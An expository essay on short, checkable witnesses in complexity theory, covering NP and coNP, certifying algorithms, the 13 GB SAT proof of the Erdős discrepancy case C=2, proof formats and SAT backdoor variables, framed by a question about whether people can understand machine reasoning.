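# When hard computations have short witnesses that a person can check

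## What is a witness, and when can a person check one?

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a machine needs to solve them. Much of it concerns problems that are far harder to solve than to check. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) compare these problems to crosswords, since filling in the grid takes effort but checking someone else's solution is quick. The filled-in grid is a *witness*, which is text that, together with the question, lets a checker confirm the answer with far less work than finding it. Machines now answer questions whose full working no person could read, and a witness may be the only part of that work a person can inspect.

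In *Scaling-up AI Systems*, a short slide deck, Selman, Gomes and Williams asked, "When do we have short witnesses for complex computational tasks?" They wanted to know about the typical case for three families of task: NP-complete problems (roughly, finding a solution that meets many constraints), #P problems (counting the solutions) and PSPACE problems (planning, or winning a game against an opponent). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, funded the project, and Selman spoke at its workshop for grant recipients on 4 January 2017, according to Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*. According to the institute's grant page, *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023), the 24,950-dollar project aims to work out whether AI systems could go from human-level to super-human ability, and how fast. Witnesses were not part of that original plan.

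The question comes from a worry that machine reasoning is moving further beyond what people can follow. Selman told Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, that in some areas of mathematics machines take billions of reasoning steps in a fraction of a second, and that people have "no ability to do that kind of reasoning". The hypothesis on the slides is that the decisions of such machines need not be opaque, and that people may remain able to understand them even as machines move up to harder classes of problem. This cautious hypothesis rests on evidence from one field, automated reasoning, where a few dozen "backdoor" variables can often account for the behaviour of a problem with millions.

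### Satisfiability and the class NP

The standard example of a hard problem with easy witnesses is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false setting of the variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Here is a formula from Arora and Barak, with the variables renamed:

$$(a \lor \lnot b \lor c) \land (b \lor \lnot c \lor d) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor \lnot d)$$

Each bracket is a clause, and a clause holds if at least one of its entries is true. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true, the first clause holds because of $a$, the second because of $b$ and the third because of $c$, whatever the value of $d$. Those three values are the witness, and checking them took one line. Four variables have only 16 settings, so the witness was also easy to find. A hundred variables have about $10^{30}$ settings. Good solvers skip nearly all of them on many formulas, but nobody knows a method that is fast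 on every formula. Checking a proposed setting still takes one pass through the clauses.

The *verifier* is the procedure or person that reads the question and the witness and accepts or rejects. Arora and Barak define the class NP through it. A problem is in NP if there is a verifier $M$ that runs in polynomial time (its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question) and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every question $x$,

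$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a } u \text{ of length } p(|x|) \text{ with } M(x,u)=1.$$

The double arrow combines two claims. The left-to-right direction is *completeness*, which means that every true yes has a witness that the verifier accepts. The right-to-left direction is *soundness*, which means that no text can make the verifier accept a false yes. A person who already has a witness needs only soundness. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) stress this point in *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey of programs that output a witness with every answer. The user has to see that the given witness proves the given answer, but can leave it to mathematicians to show that a witness always exists.

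An everyday example of an NP task is deciding whether wedding guests can be seated at three tables so that no pair on a list of guests who have quarrelled shares a table. A seating plan that keeps every such pair apart is the witness. The task is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT was among the first problems proved NP-complete.

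### Harder questions: none, how many, who wins

Suppose the caterer claims that no three-table plan exists. One good plan would show him wrong, so the question "is peace impossible?" has a witness whenever its answer is no. Problems of this kind make up the class coNP. It is much less clear what he could show if he were right. For formulas, a witness that no setting works is called a *refutation*. Every unsatisfiable formula has one, but it may not be short. According to the published edition of *Computational Complexity*, researchers believe that unsatisfiability has no polynomial-sized proofs in general.

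The difficulty disappears with two tables instead of three. Suppose five guests stand in a ring and each has quarrelled with the next. If the first sits at table one, the second must sit at table two, the third at one, the fourth at two and the fifth at one. But the fifth has also quarrelled with the first, who is at the same table. Any ring with an odd number of guests gives the same clash. Either a two-table plan or an odd ring must exist, and both are easy to check. McConnell and colleagues use the abstract version of this as their opening example. Problems with short witnesses for both answers are in both NP and coNP, and much of the subject's interest is in how far short witnesses extend beyond these problems.

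The class #P covers counting questions, such as how many three-table plans work. Probabilities often depend on such counts, since the chance that a random plan works is the number of good plans divided by the number of all plans. Selman and colleagues put probabilistic inference in this class. A list of good plans proves that at least that many exist, but not that the list is complete. For the small formula above, a short argument does prove that exactly ten settings satisfy it. Each of the three clauses rules out two of the 16 settings, and no setting breaks two clauses, because any two clauses contain some variable with opposite signs. The clauses therefore rule out six settings in total, which leaves $16 - 6 = 10$.

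PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long the computation runs. Deciding who can win is in PSPACE for many games of bounded length, such as whether White can force a win at chess within a fixed number of moves on a board of any size. The formula can also be played as a game. Player one chooses $a$, player two $b$, player one $c$ and player two $d$, and player one wins if the formula is true. Player one can win by setting $a$ to false and then copying player two's choice of $b$ into $c$. This strategy is short enough to state in a sentence, but strategies for larger games may not be, because they must include a reply to every line of play, and the number of lines multiplies with each move.

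### What it means for the polynomial hierarchy to collapse

Some questions mix "there is" with "for all". Arora and Barak give the example of the largest independent set in a graph, which at the wedding becomes the claim that the largest group of guests without a quarrel among them has exactly 12 members. Proving this takes a quarrel-free group of 12 (there is) and an assurance that every group of 13 contains a quarrel (for all). Allowing more and more switches between "there is" and "for all" produces a tower of classes called the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP and coNP form its first level, the second level allows one switch, the third allows two, and so on. PSPACE contains the whole tower and corresponds to having no fixed limit on the number of switches.

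The hierarchy *collapses* if at some level further switches stop adding anything, so that every higher class equals that one. Take a second-level claim that there is a $u$ such that for all $v$ a quick check succeeds. Once $u$ is fixed, the rest is a coNP claim. If NP and coNP were equal, that coNP claim would have a short witness $w$ of its own, and the pair $(u, w)$ would be a short witness for the whole claim. The same step works from the inside out on longer chains, so the hierarchy would collapse to its first level, and every true statement in it would have a witness of polynomial length.

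Almost nobody expects the hierarchy to collapse. Arora and Barak present the conjecture that it does not as a natural extension of the beliefs that P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, but researchers use the conjecture to argue against claims they cannot yet disprove. If they can show that a class of problems has short witnesses only if the hierarchy collapses, they treat this as strong evidence that the witnesses do not exist. The evidence is stronger when the collapse is to a lower level, because it is safer to assume that the hierarchy does not collapse to level one or two than to make the stronger assumption that it does not collapse to level seven.

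### Every instance or most instances

All these classes are defined by *worst-case* claims, which cover every instance of a given size. A problem is in NP only if every yes-instance has a short witness. Similarly, the claim that all unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations is false if even one such formula at each size lacks one. A *typical-case* claim covers most instances from a stated source, so it would still be true if only one formula in a million at each size lacked a short refutation.

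A claim about typical formulas has to say where the formulas come from. Formulas from checking a computer chip reflect the chip's structure, while formulas with randomly drawn clauses have no such structure, so what is typical of one kind may be rare in the other. An argument from the polynomial hierarchy cannot by itself settle the question that Selman and colleagues asked, because it can show that some instances lack short witnesses, but they asked about typical instances.

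### Short, cheap to check, and informative

People who call a witness "checkable" often conflate three requirements: it is short, it takes little work to check, and a reader can learn from it why the answer is true.

A short witness is useless if the verifier has to solve the whole problem again to check it. The extreme case is an empty witness, which McConnell and colleagues exclude. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which the witness is the full record of the computation. Any program can write down each step as it runs, and each step is trivial to confirm, so in the loosest sense every computed answer has a witness. But the record is as long as the computation, so checking it saves hardly any work. It also proves only that the program ran as written, not that the program is correct. McConnell and colleagues therefore attach a formal proof of correctness to the record. They show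 that every deterministic program can be made to produce both with only a constant-factor increase in running time, but they admit that this is not a practical way to build witnesses.

Some researchers rejected their colleagues' suggestion to accept only witnesses of polynomial length, because then only problems in both NP and coNP could qualify. Their decision is sensible for software, since a long witness still protects against bugs if a machine can check it. But a witness that a person will check still needs a limit on its length.

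The demand for a reason is the easiest to overlook, because a witness can meet all the others without giving one. The number $2^{67}-1$, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, and the witness is a pair of factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. A person can check their product by long multiplication, with 108 single-digit products and about as many additions. Anyone who knows what a prime is can see that this settles the matter, but the reader still has no idea why $2^{67}-1$ is composite while $2^{61}-1$ is prime. By contrast, $2^{66}-1$ is divisible by 3 because $2^{66} = 4^{33}$ and every power of 4 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. This witness is also short, and it gives a reason that shows $2^n-1$ is composite for every even $n$ above 2.

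No formal definition captures the difference, and readers may disagree about particular cases. McConnell and colleagues call their own, milder requirement, that it be easy to see why the witness proves the answer, partly a matter of taste. The difference matters a good deal for the Selman hypothesis, which is about *understanding* machines, while the formal question on the same slides is about short witnesses. A yes to the formal question would not establish the hypothesis. The literature on certifying programs even treats the separation as an advantage. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) recommends such programs partly because users can trust them "without understanding" them.

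### Checkable by a machine, checkable by a person

A witness is *machine-checkable* if a program can confirm it in practical time, whether or not a person could follow it. Such a witness can greatly reduce the amount of code we have to trust. In 1991 the software library LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. Two years later, as Alkassar and colleagues recount, a researcher sent the library's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had wrongly classified as undrawable, together with a drawing of it. They needed days to find the bug. Afterwards they made the program output either a drawing or a small forbidden pattern inside the graph. The program has about 900 lines, while its checkers have 130. Checkers can still be wrong. A published version of another LEDA checker left out one of its tests, and Alkassar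 and colleagues later formally verified a corrected version.

A witness is *human-checkable* if it is short and simple enough for a person to go through every step in hours or days. To have a number in mind, suppose that a careful reader confirms one step every ten seconds and keeps this up for a 40-hour week. That makes 14,400 steps. The figure is only an illustration, and a generous one, since few people could hold that pace without slips. Here is what it allows if a question of size $n$ has a witness of the length shown:

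| Steps in the witness | Largest $n$ that fits in one week | Time needed for $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 14,400 | under 3 hours |
| $n^2$ | 120 | 69 weeks |
| $n^3$ | 24 | over 1,300 years |
| $2^n$ | 13 | about $10^{297}$ weeks |

Complexity theorists count the witnesses in the first three rows as short because their lengths are polynomial, which is the right cutoff for studying how difficulty grows. For a reader who has a week, only some of the witnesses in the first two rows are short enough. Even the kind that is easiest to check can be too long. A satisfying setting for a formula with a million variables has one bit per variable, so reading it at ten seconds a bit takes 69 forty-hour weeks, and checking the clauses takes more time still.

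A verifier has to read the formula as well as the witness, and no one can read a formula with millions of clauses. A person can hope to check an answer about such a formula only if the formula has a short description, as it does when it encodes a mathematical statement of a line or two. The formula behind a 2014 machine proof about the Erdős discrepancy conjecture has such a description. The proof runs to gigabytes, but Selman and colleagues think a version accessible to people is likely to exist, and they set this case as a concrete challenge.

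## Why is it easy to show that a solution exists and hard to show that none does?

In the 1930s the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how evenly a sequence of plus ones and minus ones can balance. Take signs $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$, choose a step $d$, and add up every $d$-th sign, keeping a running total. The *discrepancy* of the sequence is the largest absolute value that any running total reaches, at any step:

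$$\max_{d,k\,:\,kd\le n}\;|x_d+x_{2d}+\cdots+x_{kd}|.$$

The alternating sequence $+,-,+,-,\ldots$ keeps its running total between 0 and 1 at step 1, but at step 2 the total keeps falling because every second sign is a minus. Erdős conjectured that for every bound $C$, every infinite sequence of signs has some running total that exceeds $C$ in absolute value. There is a short proof by hand for $C=1$, but $C=2$ stayed open until a SAT solver settled it in 2014.

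### Twelve signs

Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*, give a hand proof that no sequence of 12 signs has discrepancy 1. Suppose one did. A sum of an even number of signs is even, and the only even number from $-1$ to $1$ is 0. So at every step the first two signs cancel, and so do the third and fourth, the fifth and sixth, and so on. If $x_1$ is plus, then $x_2$ is minus. At step 2, $x_2$ and $x_4$ cancel, so $x_4$ is plus, and $x_3$ must then be minus to cancel it. Carrying on like this fills the whole row:

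$$+\;-\;-\;+\;-\;+\;+\;-\;-\;+\;+\;-$$

But at step 3 the row has minus, plus, minus, minus, which add up to $-2$. If $x_1$ is minus instead, every sign flips and the total is $+2$. The first 11 signs of the row have discrepancy 1, so 11 is the maximum length.

Half of that row does no work. Five equations are enough:

$$x_3=-x_6,\quad x_5=-x_6,\quad x_{10}=-x_5,\quad x_9=-x_{10},\quad x_{12}=-x_6.$$

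They come from steps 3, 1, 5, 1 and 6, in that order. Together they give $x_3+x_6+x_9+x_{12}=-2x_6$, which is 2 or $-2$ for either value of $x_6$, so there is no need to guess $x_1$ or split into cases. The first proof is close to what a solver records while it searches. To get the second, someone has to go back over that record and keep only the steps the proof needs.

### 1,160 signs and 13 gigabytes

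In 2010 the participants in Polymath5, an online collaboration that grew out of an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, ran a custom search program for discrepancy 2. It found sequences of 1,124 signs but none longer. Bright, Kotsireas and Ganesh (2019), in *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems*, quote Gowers as saying that this convinced him 1,124 was the limit, but the actual limit is 1,160.

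In *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, Konev and Lisitsa (2014) wrote a formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is a sequence of a given length with discrepancy at most 2. A solver found a sequence of 1,160 signs in about 800 seconds. It determined that no sequence of 1,161 signs exists, and a second solver took about six hours to produce a proof of this. Any longer sequence, including an infinite one, would start with 1,161 signs, so the result also proves the conjecture for $C=2$. According to the University of Liverpool's *Maths problem solved but it’s impossible to check*, the proof took up 13 GB, when the text of Wikipedia was a 10 GB download.

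A person can check the list of 1,160 signs. Steps above 386 pick out at most two signs, which cannot add up to more than 2, so only the smaller steps need checking. They require about 7,400 running totals, which would take roughly 20 hours at ten seconds each, half the 40-hour week budgeted earlier. Nobody can check the refutation this way, and Konev and Lisitsa remark on the "noticeable asymmetry" between their two findings.

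Their second paper shrank the refutation. Following a pointer from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, they switched to a smaller encoding, with 11,847 variables and 41,970 clauses. They also fixed the sign at position 60 as plus, which loses nothing because flipping every sign leaves the discrepancy unchanged. The solver now wrote its refutation in about 800 seconds. It came to 1.67 GB, or 850.2 MB without the lines that list clauses the checker can forget. (The slides by Selman and colleagues give 8 GB, which matches neither paper.)

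### What one line of the refutation means

Each line is a clause and stands for the claim that any setting that satisfies the formula also satisfies that clause. To test the claim, the checker makes every entry of the clause false. It then looks through the formula and the earlier lines for a clause with only one entry not yet false, because that entry has to be true. Making it true may force other variables in turn. If this leads to a clause whose entries are all false, no setting can satisfy the formula and violate the line being tested, so the checker accepts the line. This format is called *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. The last line is the empty clause, which no setting can satisfy, so if the checker accepts every line, the formula has no solution.

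Here is a formula small enough to refute in two lines:

$$(a\lor b)\land(a\lor\lnot b)\land(\lnot a\lor c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot c)$$

The first line is the clause $(a)$. If $a$ were false, the first clause would force $b$ to be true, and the second clause would fail. The second line is the empty clause. With $a$ now true, the third clause forces $c$ to be true, and the fourth fails.

The solver wrote its refutation in DRUP, which is RUP with deletions. Deletion lines prove nothing, but they let the checker skip clauses that the solver has already discarded. The checker took about as long to check the 1.67 GB file as the solver had taken to write it, but it took longer, five and a half hours, to check the smaller 850.2 MB file.

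Konev and Lisitsa think it improbable that a mathematician would verify by hand "half a billion of automatically generated proof lines". At ten seconds a line, that would take about 35,000 working weeks, or more than 660 years. Half a billion lines in an 850 MB file would leave less than two bytes for each, so the count cannot be exact. If a line averages 50 bytes, there are about 17 million lines, and reading them would take 23 years, working 52 weeks a year. Even this estimate is too low, because ten seconds is not enough to check a long chain of forced values.

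The size of such a file also depends heavily on how people set up the problem, so a large file is poor evidence that a theorem has no short proof. In *On the Erdős Discrepancy Problem*, Le Bras, Gomes and Selman (2014) studied *completely multiplicative* sequences, which obey the rule $x_{ab}=x_a x_b$ for all $a$ and $b$. They found one with 127,645 signs and discrepancy 3. For 127,646 signs, their solver produced a 335 GB refutation, too big for the usual checkers of the time. With a different encoding and solver, Konev and Lisitsa refuted the same statement in 1.95 GB, about 170 times smaller.

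### Checkers, and what they leave to people

A checker can confirm that the 41,970 clauses have no solution, but not that they describe the discrepancy problem, so Konev and Lisitsa prove that by hand. On a companion web page, the University of Liverpool's *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*, they supply a short program that generates the formula, along with the commands for producing and checking the refutation. The whole job took under an hour on their desktop computer, so a sceptic can rebuild the witness without reading it. According to The Aperiodical's *Erdős discrepancy problem now less of a problem* (2014), Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was not worried that no human could check the proof, "because we can check it with other computer approaches". That is a good answer to doubts about whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't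 explain why the theorem is true.

Solvers have since produced much larger refutations. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to colour the whole numbers with two colours so that no triple with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ has a single colour. The fifth Schur number is the largest $m$ for which five colours suffice to colour the numbers from 1 to $m$ so that no triple with $a+b=c$ has a single colour. Bright and colleagues give the figures in the last two rows:

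| Problem | Largest size with a solution | Refutation for the next size | Computer time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy 1 | 11 | five equations | none needed |
| Discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 850.2 MB to 13 GB | minutes to hours |
| Pythagorean triples, two colours | 7,824 | over 200 TB | about 4 CPU years |
| Schur number, five colours | 160 | 2 PB | about 36 CPU years |

The difference is largest in the last row. There are 6,400 sums $a+b=c$ within the numbers from 1 to 160, so a person could check a five-colouring in about 18 hours. The proof that no such colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 161 takes up two million gigabytes.

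When nobody can read the proof, we have to trust the checker, which can have bugs, as the one in the LEDA library did. Marijn Heule, who computed the fifth Schur number, therefore used a checker that came with a formal proof of its correctness. For each line of a proof, a file in the LRAT format lists the earlier clauses that produce the chain of forced values. The checker follows this list instead of searching, which keeps it simple enough to verify. Like the deletion lines, these lists make the file longer but less work to check.

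### Is there a version for people?

Selman and colleagues conjectured that a proof people could follow exists, but Lisitsa was more guarded. He told the University of Liverpool that nobody knew of one, though someone might still find one. He and Konev had made a small start by trimming the formula. They found that steps up to 358 already lead to a contradiction, although steps up to 387 could matter in principle. There are two human-readable proofs of closely related results.

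One is a hand proof by the Polymath participants that completely multiplicative sequences cannot keep to discrepancy 2. Konev and Lisitsa cite it for the exact maximum length in that case, 246 signs. The multiplication rule makes the problem far smaller. Only step 1 needs checking, because the total at step $d$ is $x_d$ times a total at step 1. The signs at the primes determine all the others, and there are 53 primes up to 247. That leaves $2^{53}$ candidates, or about $10^{16}$, compared with about $10^{349}$ unrestricted sequences of 1,161 signs. With discrepancy 1, the rule produces a contradiction sooner than in the 12-sign proof. The same cancellations make $x_2$ and $x_5$ minus, so $x_{10}=x_2x_5$ must be plus, and the total after ten signs is 2.

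This hand proof does not help with sequences of 1,161 signs, because it covers only sequences that follow the multiplication rule throughout. Any sequence with more than 246 signs and discrepancy 2 must break that rule somewhere.

The other proof settles the full conjecture. In *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, Tao (2015) showed that every infinite sequence of signs has infinite discrepancy. He first used an argument from Polymath5 to reduce the problem to completely multiplicative sequences chosen at random, with values on the unit circle of the complex plane. He then used a theorem he had recently proved to show that any counterexample would have to behave much like a Dirichlet character, which is a repeating multiplicative pattern such as $+,-,0,+,-,0$. Finally, he showed that the totals of such sequences still grow without limit.

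One of Tao's examples shows how slowly they can grow. It fills the zeros in that pattern by giving $3m$ the same sign as $m$. The total of the first $n$ signs then equals the number of 1s in $n$ written in base 3, so it first reaches 4 at $n=40$ and 10 at $n=29{,}524$.

Tao's theorem implies that there is a longest sequence with discrepancy 2. If such sequences existed at every length, one could build an infinite one, which the theorem rules out, by choosing each sign so that infinitely many of them begin with the signs chosen so far. But the theorem does not give the maximum length, and Tao cites the figure of 1,160 from the solver work as a numerical example. He writes that his method could in principle give an explicit rate at which discrepancy must grow, though probably one far slower than the growth in the slowest known examples. A limit on length for discrepancy 2 obtained this way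 would presumably be enormously larger than 1,161.

Gowers (2015), in *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions*, explains why a general argument is hard to find. A proof that discrepancy tends to infinity must not also imply that every sequence of 1,000 signs has discrepancy at least 3, because that is false. He found it difficult to imagine what such a proof would be like. Tao found one, but it avoids implying this false result by establishing nothing precise about sequences of that length.

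So neither proof meets the challenge on the slides. The best direct evidence for the conjecture is that Konev and Lisitsa shortened their refutation by a factor of 15 within months, mostly by encoding the problem better. At the estimated 50 bytes a line, it would have to shrink by another factor of about 1,200 for someone to read it in a week. Better encodings alone seem unlikely to achieve that, so the conjecture probably depends on someone finding a new idea.

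### Why short refutations for every formula are unlikely

The general question is whether some proof format gives every unsatisfiable formula a refutation of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. A single formula that is hard to refute does not settle this. If such a format existed, unsatisfiability would be in NP. Every problem in coNP translates quickly into unsatisfiability, so all of coNP would be in NP. Swapping yes and no answers gives the reverse inclusion, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a format exists. As the previous section explained, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level if NP equalled coNP, which almost nobody expects.

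The claim that NP and coNP differ is about how proof length grows in the worst case, so it implies nothing about any single formula. Even if the claim is true, the formula for 1,161 could have a refutation that fits on a page.

### No-answers that do have short witnesses

For some problems, there is always a short witness when no solution exists. Suppose eight guests each need a different dish, and each can eat only some of the dishes on offer. If four of them can eat only three dishes between them, the caterer cannot serve everyone, and the names of those four are the witness. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that whenever no assignment exists, some group of guests can eat fewer dishes between them than there are people in the group. A reader can check the witness without knowing Hall's theorem, because three dishes are clearly not enough for four people who each need a different one.

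Linear programming has a similar guarantee. A bakery makes $x$ trays of bread and $y$ trays of cake, with the limits $2x+y\le 10$ on oven hours and $x+3y\le 15$ on labour, and it earns $3x+4y$. Three trays of bread and four of cake earn 25. To prove that no plan earns more, add the two limits together:

$$(2x+y)+(x+3y)=3x+4y\le 10+15=25.$$

In general, one multiplies each limit by a suitable number before adding the results. By the duality theorem, whenever a best plan exists, some choice of multipliers gives a bound exactly equal to that plan's value. If the limits contradict each other, some choice of multipliers gives $0\le -1$.

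Duality's guarantee fails when the unknowns must be whole numbers. Adding $x+y\le1$, $y+z\le1$ and $x+z\le1$ and halving the result gives $x+y+z\le1.5$. For whole numbers the sum is at most 1, but combining the inequalities this way cannot prove that, because setting all three unknowns to one half satisfies them and gives 1.5. A SAT formula is also a set of linear inequalities on variables that must be 0 or 1, since a clause like $(a\lor\lnot b\lor c)$ means $a+(1-b)+c\ge1$, so duality does not provide short refutations for SAT.

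Primes have short witnesses too, which is less obvious because "$n$ is prime" means that no smaller number above 1 divides $n$. The witness Vaughan Pratt found in 1975 is a number $a$ such that $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $n$, while $a^{(n-1)/q}$ does not for any prime $q$ dividing $n-1$. The powers of $a$ then take $n-1$ different remainders before repeating. For $n=7$ and $a=3$ the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. None of these remainders can share a factor above 1 with $n$, and together they make up all the numbers from 1 to $n-1$, so $n$ is prime. Each $q$ needs its own witness to show that it is prime, but the numbers shrink so fast that the total length stays polynomial in the number of digits of $n$.

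Pratt's method supplies a witness that $2^{61}-1$ is prime, which the previous section stated without one. The number just below it, $2^{61}-2$, has 12 different prime factors, the largest of them only 1,321. Checking the witness requires computing 13 powers, each with about 60 squarings of numbers of up to 19 digits. A program does this in an instant, but by hand the squarings take some 280,000 single-digit products, or about 19 weeks' work at ten seconds each, not counting the divisions.

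Matching guests to dishes, linear programming and testing for primes also have fast algorithms, so short witnesses for both yes and no answers may be a hint that a problem is easier than it looks. Factoring is the usual counterexample. A full list of a number's prime factors, with Pratt's witnesses attached, proves whether or not the number has a factor below a given size, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find that list.

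### The language of the proof

The length of a refutation can depend on which steps the format allows. *Resolution* is a format with a single rule: from $(A\lor x)$ and $(B\lor\lnot x)$, conclude $(A\lor B)$. Every RUP line abbreviates a chain of these steps, so the discrepancy refutation is a compressed resolution proof.

A formula can state that $n+1$ pigeons each have a hole to themselves when there are only $n$ holes. It has a variable $p_{i,j}$ for "pigeon $i$ is in hole $j$", a clause for each pigeon requiring it to be in some hole, and clauses that stop any two pigeons from sharing. A person can see that the formula has no solution by counting the pigeons and the holes. This is Hall's witness again, with all the pigeons as the group that is short of holes. Resolution has no short version of this counting argument. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of its shortest refutations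 of these formulas grows exponentially with $n$. A solver whose working amounts to a resolution proof needs exponential time on them, whatever its search strategy.

Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976. *Extended resolution* adds the right to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation. Cook's abbreviation is

$$q_{i,j}\;\leftrightarrow\;p_{i,j}\lor(p_{i,n}\land p_{n+1,j}).$$

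Extended resolution can refute the claim that $n+1$ pigeons can each have a separate hole when there are only $n$ holes. The proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the one the last pigeon left. If the original pigeons all had separate holes, the remaining $n$ pigeons now have separate holes among the remaining $n-1$. Proving this takes a modest number of resolution steps, and repeating the move eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The whole refutation has about $n^4$ steps. No one has proved that any family of formulas needs extended resolution refutations of more than polynomial length.

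Other problems show the same pattern as the pigeonhole problem. Bright and colleagues cite work by Van Gelder and Spence on combinatorial designs that do not exist. Some of these have very easy intuitive proofs of non-existence, yet they give small formulas that are extremely hard for solvers to refute. Later solver formats such as DRAT accept proof lines that introduce definitions, but a solver still has to find a useful one.

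The size of the 850 MB refutation for 1,161 signs may therefore reflect the language it is written in, which does not allow definitions. Nobody has shown that the refutation must be long in a richer language. Konev and Lisitsa hoped that a smaller file would help people find patterns and lemmas in it. But the key lemma in Cook's proof is about $q$, a variable that does not appear in the original formula, so trimming a resolution proof could not have produced it.

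## Can a few key variables explain what a solver found?

SAT solvers often settle formulas with a million variables, although worst-case theory gives no reason to expect it. In *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) explained this by proposing that the difficulty of many practical formulas lies in a small set of variables, which they called a *backdoor*. Once these variables have values, a fast routine can solve the rest of the formula. The Selman hypothesis rests mainly on this idea.

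The fast routine is the *sub-solver*, and it must meet four conditions:

- It runs in polynomial time.
- It either gives up on a formula or settles it correctly, with a solution if there is one.
- It recognises a formula with no clauses left as true, and one containing a clause with no entries left as false.
- If it can settle a formula, it can also settle what remains after any variable gets a value.

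The standard example is *unit propagation*, the chain of forced values that proof checkers use.

A set of variables is a backdoor for a given sub-solver if *some* setting of them lets the sub-solver find a solution. It is a *strong backdoor* if, after *every* setting of them, the sub-solver either finds a solution or shows that none exists. Only satisfiable formulas have ordinary backdoors, which later papers call weak. Here is an example:

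$$(\lnot a\lor b)\land(\lnot a\lor c)\land(a\lor b\lor c)\land(a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot b\lor d)\land(\lnot c\lor d)$$

Unit propagation cannot start here, because every clause has at least two entries. If $a$ is true, the first two clauses force $b$ and $c$ to be true, the fifth forces $d$, and all six clauses hold. So $a$ alone is a backdoor. It is not a strong one, because making $a$ false forces nothing. But $a$ and $b$ together are a strong backdoor:

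| $a$ | $b$ | What unit propagation does |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | makes $c$ and $d$ true: a solution |
| true | false | finds the first clause broken |
| false | true | makes $c$ false and $d$ true: a solution |
| false | false | makes $c$ and $d$ true: a solution |

The *backbone* is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. In this formula it is $d$, which is true in all three solutions. Making $d$ true doesn't force any other variable, so $d$ is not a backdoor. A formula has only one backbone but may have many backdoors. Here $b$ alone is also a backdoor, if set to false.

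### Twelve variables out of 6,783

To measure backdoors in practice, Williams and colleagues modified Satz-rand, a solver that makes some of its choices at random. The modified version recorded which variables the solver guessed values for, and kept the smallest number of variables it had to set before its simplification routine found a solution.

| Formula | Variables | Clauses | Backdoor | Share of variables |
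|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics.d (a delivery plan) | 6,783 | 437,431 | 12 | 0.18% |
| 3bitadd32 (an adder circuit) | 8,704 | 32,316 | 53 | 0.61% |
| pipe_01 | 7,736 | 26,087 | 23 | 0.30% |
| qg_30_1 | 1,235 | 8,523 | 14 | 1.13% |
| qg_35_1 | 1,597 | 10,658 | 15 | 0.94% |

All five formulas were satisfiable, and the backdoors were ordinary rather than strong. Williams and colleagues wrote that they were still adapting the procedure to unsatisfiable formulas and strong backdoors. Li and van Beek later found larger backdoors in larger formulas, and *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (Gaspers, 2013) reproduces their results. On formulas from a 2008 solver competition, the backdoors usually contained less than 0.5% of the variables, but a reader would still have to deal with hundreds of them.

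Williams and colleagues call the backdoor, in a sense, a "witness" that the formula is satisfiable. The values of its 12 variables are a compressed form of the solution, because the sub-solver can recover the delivery plan's other 6,771 values from them. But the full solution is already a witness, and using the short version also requires running the sub-solver. At ten seconds a value, the short version takes two minutes to read and the full one about 19 hours. Either way, the checker must also check 437,431 clauses, which would take a person about 30 forty-hour weeks at ten seconds a clause.

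It is also unclear what a reader would learn from the 12 variables. Williams and colleagues did not work out what the variables stood for in the delivery plan, and other sets might have worked just as well. For a smaller logistics formula with 828 variables, one of Li and van Beek's search methods found 584,257 different backdoors of 24 variables, so no single backdoor can be called the reason that the plan works.

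Some backdoors are small only because of how people write formulas. A formula about a circuit has a variable for every wire, but the input variables determine all the others. Williams and colleagues point out that these independent variables form a backdoor for unit propagation. The formula for a circuit with 20 inputs and a million wires therefore has a backdoor containing 0.002% of its variables, whatever the circuit does.

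### Two to the power of $k$

To confirm that a formula has no solution, a reader has to check that every setting of a strong backdoor fails, and $k$ variables have $2^k$ settings. A strong backdoor the size of the one in the delivery plan would leave up to 4,096 cases, which would take about 11 hours to read at ten seconds each. One the size of the adder's would leave about $9\times10^{15}$ cases, which would take 12 billion years at 40 hours a week. A reader who cannot follow the sub-solver through a case has to trust its result, and these estimates assume that ten seconds is enough to follow it.

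Strong backdoors can be much larger than ordinary ones for the same formula. In *Tradeoffs in Backdoors*, Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2008) examined a satisfiable formula about the options on Mercedes cars, which had 1,909 variables. The smallest ordinary backdoor they found had 18 variables, and the smallest strong one they found had 153.

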